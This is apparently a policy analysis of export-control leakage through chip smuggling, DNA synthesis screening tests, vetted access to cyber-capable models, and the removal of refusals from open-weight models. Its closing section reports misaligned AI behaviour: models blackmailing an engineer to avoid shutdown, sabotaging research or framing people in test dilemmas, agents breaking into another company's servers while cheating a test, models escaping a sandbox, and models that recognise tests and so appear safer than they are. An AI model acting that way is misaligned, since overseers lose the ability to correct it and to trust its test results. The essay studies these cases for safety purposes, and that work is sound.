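These totals cover almost the same range as Epoch's 90% interval for this method, which is 180,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggling is either a modest supplement to China's legal supply or its largest source of chips, depending on the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch based its estimate of that rate partly on the rates it uses for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It gives the top of its range as 80% in the main text but 60% in a note. Chip smuggling could be easier to detect than tax evasion, because servers are bulky and their makers keep sales records, or harder, because selling the chips is legal inside China.

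Smuggling counts as detected here if someone eventually found out about it. When investigators catch a regular smuggler, they often learn about earlier shipments that they were too late to stop. So even with a detection rate of 25%, officials may intercept very few chips.

### The second estimate, from resale markets

Epoch also estimated the total number of smuggled chips from sales in China, by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch used a range of 38 to 150 sellers for that year, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. On the logarithmic scale that Epoch used, the middle values are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the estimate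 to about 146,000. A few very large sellers could make the total much higher.

For 2024 and 2025 together, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch averaged the two methods, giving more weight to the first because it rests on specific cases. The combined median is 660,000, about a third of China's computing power, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median is closer to the higher of the two estimates because both have a long upper tail, so an occasional very high value from either pulls the average up.

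The combined interval has a higher lower bound than either separate interval. Averaging the two estimates justifies this extra confidence only if their errors are largely independent, and they may not be. Five of the 12 smuggling cases are also evidence for the resale estimate, and both methods depend on what a few journalists found. If Chinese companies import many chips through channels no reporter has noticed, both estimates could be too low. The true total could also be below 290,000 if the Megaspeed allegations are wrong and investigators have already found most of the rest.

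### How the other estimates compare

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk started from that figure, added its own estimate for 2025, and arrived at a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents.

| | Period | Median estimate | 90% interval |
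| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch and ChinaTalk mostly agree about the number of chips. Their estimates differ largely because Epoch thinks more of the chips were Blackwells, Nvidia's newer and faster generation. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch's resale method also follows CNAS. New cases can also change the estimates. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors announced the Super Micro case, and another case of that size could change it by a similar amount.

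C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, counted only what it could document. It found Chinese government records of universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found trade data on 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. Together these come to about 0.6% of the value of the alleged Super Micro scheme. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the problem, and they do not contradict the larger estimates. They suggest that public records mostly reveal small purchases, while big schemes are found when someone investigates a particular company.

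### What prosecutors have proved

The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch's list of allegations, so their outcomes matter a great deal.

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro and two other people linked to the company. They allegedly planned to send about $2.5 billion worth of American AI technology to China, using a company in Southeast Asia to hide the real buyers. One of them, a contractor called Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The plea makes it much more likely that the scheme existed, but it does not show how many chips reached China. According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly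 traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, although other passages imply that at least half of the total got there.

The Megaspeed case is much less certain. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at the sites it checked. The other 50,000 or so could be in China, in storage or at a site that nobody inspected. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says inspections by American officials, Malaysian officials and Nvidia found no evidence of it. Nvidia says the claims of diversion were "thoroughly investigated and debunked", according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). But the US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Open Magazine's *US Vows Legal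 Action Against Megaspeed in Chip Probe* (2026) describes a joint government statement of 16 November that promised action against any criminal conduct, but reports no charges.

Other countries have begun to prosecute too. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager, over the alleged sale of 130 servers to Chinese customers. It was the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee for illegal exports, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

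These cases move slowly compared with the technology. The alleged Super Micro scheme began around 2024, and the first guilty plea came about two years later. The Commerce Department also opened its Megaspeed investigation in 2024. AI chips do much of their most valuable work in their first few years, and American officials can't recover them once they are running in China. Prosecution therefore helps mainly by deterring future smugglers.

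Whether penalties deter chip smuggling depends on the profit. Epoch estimates that smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the mark-up on $2.5 billion of equipment could be at least $1.25 billion. If the authorities catch one smuggler in four, penalties would have to be worth more than $5 billion to deter smuggling on that scale, and few brokers could pay that much. The prospect of prison may deter individuals more than any fine, and server makers also have a legitimate business to lose.

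The November rule requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security chose because it thinks chips are unusually likely to be diverted there. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. The rule does not cover India, although C4ADS traced some shipments through it. If shipments to India and other uncovered countries now rise faster than their data centres can absorb them, the rule will have moved some of the smuggling instead of stopping it.

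Chips with reliable built-in location verification would make these checks much cheaper, since an inspector could query thousands of them without visiting. This technical fix would be useful only if an institution acted on the results.

### Leakage and effect

Controls on access to computing power can work even when many chips get around them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Google alone owned about 25%, and the five largest American owners together had more than 70%. Epoch's median estimate for smuggling would add about 3 percentage points to China's share, and ChinaTalk's figure for rented chips would add another 5, giving China access to about 14%. At the top of Epoch's range for smuggling, the total would still be only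 about 18%.

The amount of computing power smuggled into China is large relative to China's supply, but much less so relative to that of the United States. People who call the controls a failure tend to cite the first comparison, and people who defend them cite the second.

Neither comparison shows how much the controls achieved, because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without them. Good evidence suggests they would have bought more. They bought 1.5 million H20s while they could, and buyers have paid up to twice the normal price for smuggled chips. But China's share is small partly for other reasons. American companies have spent enormous sums on data centres, which would have reduced China's share under any policy. The Chinese government also restricted H20 imports after the United States had allowed them again.

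The controls may also have strengthened Huawei as a substitute for Nvidia. Epoch found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, after official Nvidia exports paused. It is unclear how well the Chinese chips perform in practice. American licensing officers have no control over a Chinese developer's use of Huawei chips. A developer that switches may not return to Nvidia if the rules loosen, because it will have rewritten its software for Huawei's chips.

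### Why Chinese models are only months behind

China still seems to be only months behind in AI despite having much less computing power, which suggests that computing power is not decisive. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months in late 2025. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, so this is also a rough guide to how far behind China was.

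Suppose leading developers use four times as much computing power for training each year. A developer with a fifth as much would reach any given level about 14 months after the leaders, since

log 5 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.16 years

China has about a fifth of the computing power of the five big American companies, even after counting smuggled and rented chips. The measured lag is roughly half of what a crude calculation from that share predicts. Smuggling and renting can't explain the difference, because the calculation already includes those chips.

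A better explanation is that matching an ability costs less than developing it first. The first company to build a model with some ability pays for many failed experiments. Its followers know the goal is achievable, can read published research, and can train on the leading model's answers. Chip controls do nothing to prevent this. If this explanation is right, the lag should grow if leading companies publish less and make their models' answers harder to collect, even if the supply of chips stays the same.

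The controls might instead have an effect that the lag doesn't measure. A company needs chips to train its best model, run experiments and serve customers. If it is short of chips, it may concentrate its supply on one excellent model, then serve fewer people or serve them more slowly. The high price of smuggled chips and the scale of renting abroad fit this explanation. Researchers could test it by comparing how much people use Chinese and American companies' models, and how often each company limits customers' use.

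The lag may also have little to do with the controls. American companies started earlier and had more money, so Chinese ones might have trailed them anyway. The best test would measure the lag in the same way before and after each change in the rules. If the lag grew a year or so after the October 2023 rule or the H20 restriction, and shrank after deliveries of H200s, that would be good evidence that the controls mattered. A single figure from late 2025 can't show this. The controls have probably reduced China's computing power, but the evidence so far that they have kept Chinese models behind is much weaker.

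### The computing power needed to remove refusals

Chip controls and refusal training look very different once a developer has released a model's weights. Engineers estimate that training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token of training text, and that running the model takes about 2 per parameter per token it reads or writes.

A developer might train a 100-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens. An H100 can sustain perhaps 400 trillion operations a second.

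| Task | Operations | Time on H100 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train the model from scratch | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | About 3,900 chips for three months |
| Retrain it on a million tokens to remove refusals | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 25 minutes of one chip's work |
| Write a 1,000-token answer | 2 × 10¹⁴ | Half a second of one chip's work |

In practice the model would need several chips to fit in memory, and people spend longer preparing and testing than the table suggests. The amount of retraining also varies between models. But the original training takes 20 million times as much computing power as the retraining in this example, so even large errors would not change the conclusion. Anyone with the skill to retrain the model and access to a single server can remove its refusals and use it.

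A typical server holds eight such chips, while the threshold in the November rule is equivalent to about 760. A small criminal group therefore needs about a hundredth of the computing power that would attract a licensing officer's attention, and the officer is looking for Chinese companies anyway. These figures make it fairly clear which actors each fix can stop:

| Actor | Refusal training | Chip controls |
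| --- | --- | --- |
| Novice with a commercial chatbot | Often stops them | No effect |
| Skilled person with an open-weight model and one server | No effect after retraining | Almost no effect |
| Group that wants thousands of copies of an open-weight model working at once | No effect after retraining | Can limit the scale or raise the price |
| Chinese company or agency that trains its own leading model | No effect | Can cause delay, unless it smuggles, rents or uses Chinese chips |

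The second row is the worrying one, because neither fix does much about it. The best protection against that person is the developer's original decision about whether to release the weights. Chip controls can affect how capable the released model is, but only if they constrain its developer. If the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies that are short of chips, the controls may delay when a criminal can download a model with a given ability. That would benefit people far outside the competition between the two countries, but it depends on the controls lengthening the lag, which is the part of the case with the weakest evidence.

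### Fixed thresholds and better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. If the amount needed halves every *h* years, a model that takes *C* operations today will take

*C* ÷ 2^(*t*/*h*)

after *t* years. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Suppose the requirement halves every year. A developer could then match a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 with only a quarter as many in January 2027, and the threshold would no longer cover it.

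The limit on rented chips will also allow far more as algorithms improve. A customer that rents 760 H100s, just under the limit, would take about 15 months to train the 100-billion-parameter model in the example. If algorithms improve at the same assumed rate, a customer that starts a year later under the same limit could train an equally good model in less than eight months, and one that starts two years later could do it in less than four.

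A fixed threshold for individual chips also covers more ordinary products as chips get faster, and companies press officials to raise it. The January 2026 conditions for sales to China set the limit at a TPP of 21,000, more than four times the 2023 threshold. The Bureau can change a limit faster than Congress can amend a statute, but it can also do so under commercial or diplomatic pressure.

How much this erosion matters depends on the purpose of the control. If the purpose is to keep the United States ahead of China, an advantage in chips still helps, because better algorithms benefit both sides. But a control meant to keep an ability, such as finding flaws in hospital software, from everyone who might misuse it can only delay its spread, because the computing power needed keeps falling until one server can supply it. Refusal training on an open-weight model lasts even less time against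 a skilled user, who can remove it on the day of release.

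## Tests of checks on buyers and users: DNA orders and cyber-capable models

Researchers can't test a whole law in a laboratory, but they can test an institutional fix that checks buyers or users much as they test a chatbot, by trying to get past it. The check accepts or rejects each applicant, so a tester can apply under a false name and count the acceptances. Researchers have done this to companies that sell synthetic DNA. The same method would work on the programmes that give vetted security specialists access to AI companies' most capable models.

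The main technical alternative to both checks is a model that refuses harmful requests. If someone wants to make a virus, a chatbot can refuse to help, or a DNA supplier can refuse to sell them the material.

### How DNA suppliers check orders

A biologist who needs a gene usually sends its sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA and posts it. The supplier's software compares the sequence with a database of known ones. *Beyond sequence similarity* explains that the software flags the order if the best match is a sequence of concern, such as part of a dangerous virus or toxin, and otherwise clears it.

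Checking the customer is a separate safeguard. Staff can ask who the buyer is, where they work and whether their institution's biosafety officer can confirm that they need the DNA. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the US health department, also recommends keeping records of such sales. It asks makers of benchtop synthesisers, which produce DNA in the customer's own laboratory, to do similar checks.

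Software picks out the orders that need attention, and people decide about the buyers. False alarms make this expensive because someone has to look into each one while the customer waits. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a test of BLAST, the standard program for comparing sequences, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly pointed to a sequence of concern.

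### The 1918 influenza test

*Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026) describes the best-known test of these checks. The researchers placed orders with 38 suppliers for disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people. They limited the disguise so that any supplier following the US guidance of the time should have recognized the fragments. The buyer used a false name and the office address of a nonprofit with no laboratory. Esvelt (2024) told the US Senate that the FBI had approved the test.

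Thirty-six of the 38 suppliers shipped the fragments. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 36 included 12 of the 13 members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen orders. The other 24 were among the 25 non-members, so membership made little visible difference, although the two groups received differently disguised orders. Only one of the 36 asked for proof of authorisation. It asked about fragments of the ricin toxin, which were also part of the test, and sent the influenza fragments without comment.

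Incentives explain part of what looks like a software failure. Several consortium members told Edison and colleagues that they had recognised the sequences and shipped them anyway, because each fragment was legal and harmless by itself. If they had asked for authorisation, they would have lost customers to less careful competitors. The test can't show how many of the 36 suppliers shipped sequences they had recognised and how many noticed nothing.

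The researchers sent a second round of orders to eight American suppliers outside the consortium, several weeks after law enforcement officials were due to speak to the companies. This time they didn't disguise the influenza fragments. All eight shipped. If the officials did make contact as planned, a warning with no legal duty behind it did not stop any of them from shipping.

A legal duty seems to have worked better in France. In 2024 suppliers learned that French law covered certain pieces of DNA from listed pathogens and that violations carried criminal liability. Edison and colleagues report that use of screening tools then rose markedly, specifically among suppliers that served French researchers. These suppliers had earlier declined to adopt even free tools. This is some of the best evidence in any of these fields that a mandate can spread an existing technical fix, since neither the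 price nor the quality of the tools explains the change. But Edison and colleagues give no figures for the increase, and Esvelt helped found SecureDNA, which offers one of the free tools.

The influenza test has limits too. It took place before July 2024, so it doesn't measure what suppliers do now. But IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* describes ordering a short piece of the Ebola genome in 2025 and having it delivered to a shared office without any questions. The suppliers broke no law. A buyer would also need considerable skill to make a virus from the fragments, and the 1918 strain is unlikely to cause a pandemic today because related modern strains have left people with some immunity.

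### Screening software and AI-designed proteins

A supplier that investigates every flagged order still depends on its software to flag the right ones. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft led a test of the kind of screening software suppliers use, published in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). His team used AI design tools to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins, which existed only on computers. The software failed to flag thousands of them.

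The team and the software's makers then developed and deployed a fix, after which the software flagged 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The other 3% matter because an attacker needs only one design that works and gets through. Nobody knows whether any of the missed designs would work. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggests that the AI tools it tested may not be able to produce a protein that keeps its function and differs enough to escape the repaired software.

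Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues retested four repaired screening tools on fragments of 5,505 dangerous sequences and 1,036 harmless ones (*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, 2026). Two tools performed well even on fragments as short as the new US policy's minimum length. The third missed too many dangerous sequences and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, but updated versions of both did better.

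At that minimum length, the tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. If half of the sequences were dangerous and a tool made both kinds of mistake equally often, a score of 0.5 would mean it sorted 75% of the sequences correctly, and 0.8 would mean 90%. A supplier's choice of software therefore matters a lot, and few suppliers could judge the options without an independent test.

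The retest is weak evidence about the original misses, because it included only designs that at least three of the four tools had already caught in full. The researchers expect this kind of screening to become less effective as AI design tools improve. Software that predicts what a sequence does, instead of checking what it resembles, isn't ready for use. For very short pieces of DNA, they think a reliable judgement will probably require other information, including who the customer is. The sequence alone may not reveal its purpose, and the same is true of the text of a phishing email.

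### Screening duties in the US, EU and UK

Most of the law is recent or unfinished. The table draws on NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, Mehta and Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026), and work by Edison and colleagues.

| | Status in early December 2026 | Who has to do what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Policy issued on 5 November 2026, fully in force in October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers |
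| European Union | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 | All sellers and makers would have to screen, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue |
| France | In force | Rules cover certain pieces of DNA from listed pathogens |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 | No legal duty to screen |

To be certified in the United States, a supplier will have to verify its customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years and use software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Under the previous framework, suppliers could choose any software (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). NIST will also run its own test attacks on the software and the suppliers, in effect making tests like the influenza one routine. New benchtop synthesisers will have to refuse any job that verified software hasn't authorised.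 A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

The policy reaches suppliers only through customers who receive federal money. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, and a criminal wouldn't apply for it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), points out that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use. It only encourages manufacturers to buy them back. NIST has also been given a great deal of work without a guaranteed budget for it.

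Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to private buyers. Large suppliers support legislation for the whole US market, which makes sense if they already pay for screening and their competitors don't. In GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), scientists, technologists and former White House officials asked for a mandatory rule.

An American rule could also affect suppliers abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30% to 40% of worldwide DNA purchases. Foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to these buyers, so Mehta and Hopkins think a national rule could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders.

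### Trying several suppliers

Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, has proposed targets for 2030. As Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set them out, more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those catch a given order. A buyer who picks one supplier at random would then fail 72% of the time. One who tries three would get the DNA from at least one of them about 63% of the time, since

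1 − 0.72³ ≈ 0.63

Reporting makes this strategy much riskier for the buyer. The chance that at least one of the three suppliers flags the order is

1 − 0.28³ ≈ 0.98

If suppliers only refuse flagged orders, the buyer loses a little time. If they also report those orders to the FBI, as the new US policy requires of verified screeners, shopping around almost guarantees that the authorities hear about the attempt. This works only if someone reads the report and acts before the buyer can use the DNA. The calculation also assumes that the buyer doesn't know which suppliers are careless. Sentinel Bio's targets therefore include keeping enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily identify the careless suppliers.

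By one measure, current coverage is well below the target. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. The share of DNA that suppliers screen is probably higher than this suggests, because the biggest suppliers commonly screen and some suppliers may screen without announcing it. Lists of dangerous sequences also differ. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* warns that a customer could submit the same order to several companies, hoping that one would not flag it.

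### How much AI helps a novice

An AI model's refusals can prevent only the harm that its help would have caused, while a check on DNA orders can also stop people who never used AI. To compare the two, researchers need to know how much AI raises a beginner's chance of success.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the trial whose results surprised forecasters, is the best evidence on laboratory work. It compared novices with and without AI. The 153 participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from DNA, working in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

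Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded at the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to almost tripling it. Combining results across tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge effect from the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

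AI helped much more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), across eight sets of biology problems, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. About nine in ten participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study was small, with 57 participants.

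If AI multiplies the chance of success by *r*, and the same number of people try either way, then perfect refusals would prevent at most this share of the successful attempts:

1 − 1/*r*

If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, as the laboratory estimate suggests, refusals could prevent 29% of successes. A DNA check that stops 72% of buyers would do much better, and refusals could match it only if AI made success about 3.6 times as likely. If buyers can try three suppliers without being reported, the check stops only 37% of them, and refusals could match it at 1.6 times. The case for the DNA check therefore depends heavily on suppliers reporting what they flag.

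These figures are weaker evidence for the check than they seem. AI might encourage more people to try, and refusals might discourage them. The models in the trial are also more than a year older than today's. If a trial of current models found that the fourfold improvement on computer tasks carried over to the laboratory, refusals would be much more valuable, at least on models whose users can't remove them. A DNA check would still be worth having, because it works the same way however the buyer learned what to order.

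### The restricted release of Mythos

A model developer faces a similar choice in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers want the same help. The developer can refuse nearly all such requests or decide who may make them.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, to about 50 organisations under Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that secure important software (Davison, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, 2026). By June about 150 had received the preview (TechSpot, *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*, 2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public that month but kept Mythos restricted. In August it offered Mythos 5 to more defenders through its security product and announced a $35 million fund for open-source software (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*).

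In October Anthropic merged its vetting programmes into one with three tiers. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean summary, describes the checks:

- Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins and analysing malicious software. Individual researchers can apply.
- Red Team Access covers simulated attacks on a client's systems, and only organisations can apply.
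- Specialized Access is the highest tier, with the fewest blocks and the strictest requirements for identity and security.

Users must let Anthropic retain their data. By 15 December, those with Defense Access must also adopt a login method that resists phishing and stop using API keys, which are strings of characters that give access to anyone who copies them. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a trade in which specialists accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters. The monitoring matters because vetting establishes only who someone was when they applied, and can't rule out a dishonest employee or a stolen account.

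OpenAI started its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and companies could apply for whole teams. In April it announced plans to expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and gave the most thoroughly vetted users a model trained to refuse security work less often. OpenAI admitted individuals early and in large numbers, while Anthropic started with a few large organisations. OpenAI's approach served freelance researchers better, but each extra user is another account that someone could steal or misuse.

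### Benefits, leaks and wrongful refusals

Defenders have used Mythos to find many software flaws. The first partners had reported more than 10,000 by early June. BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, which relays a Reuters report, puts the total for April to July at over 100,000.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. In October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, although finding flaws was easier than ever. If it takes two hours to check whether a reported flaw is real, checking 100,000 reports would take 110 people about a year, before anyone writes a repair or persuades users to install it. The number of serious flaws that the programme's partners repaired before attackers used them would be a better measure of its success than the number found.

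Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a small group had used Mythos Preview without permission, apparently through an outside contractor's systems. Anthropic said it was investigating. The group had not needed to fool anyone vetting applicants, which suggests that tests of access controls should cover contractors as well as the application form.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) reports that the safeguards on the company's public models block most cyber work. It also reports that the company is still trying to reduce wrongful refusals for people who are only writing secure code, but it gives no rate for these refusals. A volunteer who maintains a small program may therefore get less help than a bank, even if the bank's software depends on that program. Anthropic's free scans for open-source projects, announced in October, should help.

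Governments can also shut out legitimate users. In June 2026 a US export order forced Anthropic to shut down some versions of Mythos. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos kept access to the preview, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost it. On 27 June, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the US Commerce Secretary had since allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for trusted defenders. ENISA is clearly a defender, so its exclusion had little to do with the risk that it would attack anyone.

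Nobody seems to have published a test of these programmes comparable to the influenza one, though it would be simple to design. Testers could invent security companies of varying plausibility, apply to each AI developer for access, and count how many were accepted. They could also recruit real defenders, such as the only technician at a rural clinic, and count how many were rejected. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* sets out a similar plan for DNA suppliers, varying both the customers and the sequences. Until someone runs such a test, outsiders mostly have to trust the companies about how well vetted access works, whereas they have measured how easily people can jailbreak the public models.

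### Why DNA is easier to control than information

If a DNA supplier refuses an order, the buyer has to find another supplier, a benchtop synthesiser or a different way to get the material. A user whom Anthropic refuses can try another company's model or wait some months for an open-weight one. Vetting by one company therefore mostly delays determined attackers, unless every developer with an equally capable model also vets its users and none of them releases the weights.

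DNA is easier to control through access checks than cyber-capable models are. A supplier has to make and ship each order, which leaves time to ask questions, whereas a chatbot's users expect an answer in seconds. Someone who learns of a software flaw can also easily send the details to a thousand others, while someone with a tube of DNA needs equipment and skill to make more.

Legitimate demand for the dangerous item is also much rarer in biology than in cybersecurity. Suppose a DNA supplier receives 10,000 orders a month and one matches a dangerous virus. An employee can call that customer. If a chatbot receives 10 million programming requests a day and 1% involve security flaws, the developer would have to examine 100,000 of them daily. The developer has little choice but to vet users in advance or let software refuse requests, and either method will turn away many innocent people.

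As long as a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can monitor vetted users and cut them off, whereas a DNA supplier can't recall DNA it has shipped. The developer loses this control over anyone who runs a stolen copy of the model's weights.

DNA screening also has to last longer than restrictions on cyber-capable models. A software flaw stops being useful to attackers once everyone has installed the repair, so restricting a model for six months can be worthwhile if defenders use that time to find and repair flaws. The genomes of some pandemic viruses have been public for years and will stay dangerous until people have immunity or good treatments. Gronvall therefore regards DNA screening as necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals.

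## Case reports of misaligned behaviour: retraining, pauses and release rules

Checks on buyers and users don't help when the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, which researchers call misalignment. In July 2026, for example, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers without being told to. A developer can respond with a technical fix, retraining the model to behave better, or an institutional one, changing the rules on when its staff may train, use or release a model. The evidence on retraining comes mainly from experiments, and the evidence on rules from a few incidents that the companies involved mostly reported themselves.

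### Retraining Claude

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to make its models behave better in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model reading a company's email learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Other dilemmas gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

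Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame a gap in earlier safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations and gave Claude little practice using software tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model falls back on patterns in the text it first learned from, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

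They then retrained Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often it misbehaved:

| Added training material | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| About the same amount, with the model also explaining its ethical reasoning | 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the same kind | 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 1% |

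The advice worked only if it was good. In the final version of the advice, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%.

The improvement from the advice carried over to other situations much better than the improvement from near-copies of the test, although the two look equally successful in the last two rows of the table. Training on near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it removes a warning sign without fixing the underlying problem.

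In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Such gains survived later rounds of training. But the experiments used mostly older and smaller models, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. This exception is serious because the agents in the July break-in were trying to cheat on a test.

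### Lower test scores and suspicious models

More recent Claude models have done much better on another test, in which Anthropic put them in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and its successor Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

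This looks like a twelvefold improvement, but the newer model may also be better at recognising tests. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *r* of situations when it doesn't suspect a test, always behaves well when it does, and suspects one in a share *s* of tests. The tests will then show a misbehaviour rate of

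*r* × (1 − *s*)

If Mythos 5.2 were really no better than Mythos 5, with *r* still at 39%, suspicion in 92% of the scenarios would be enough to produce the measured 3.1%.

That worst case probably isn't the whole explanation. A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 3.3% on the sandbox test, although it voiced suspicion less often than Mythos 5.2. Anthropic could learn more by disguising some tests as ordinary work and checking whether misbehaviour rises as suspicion falls.

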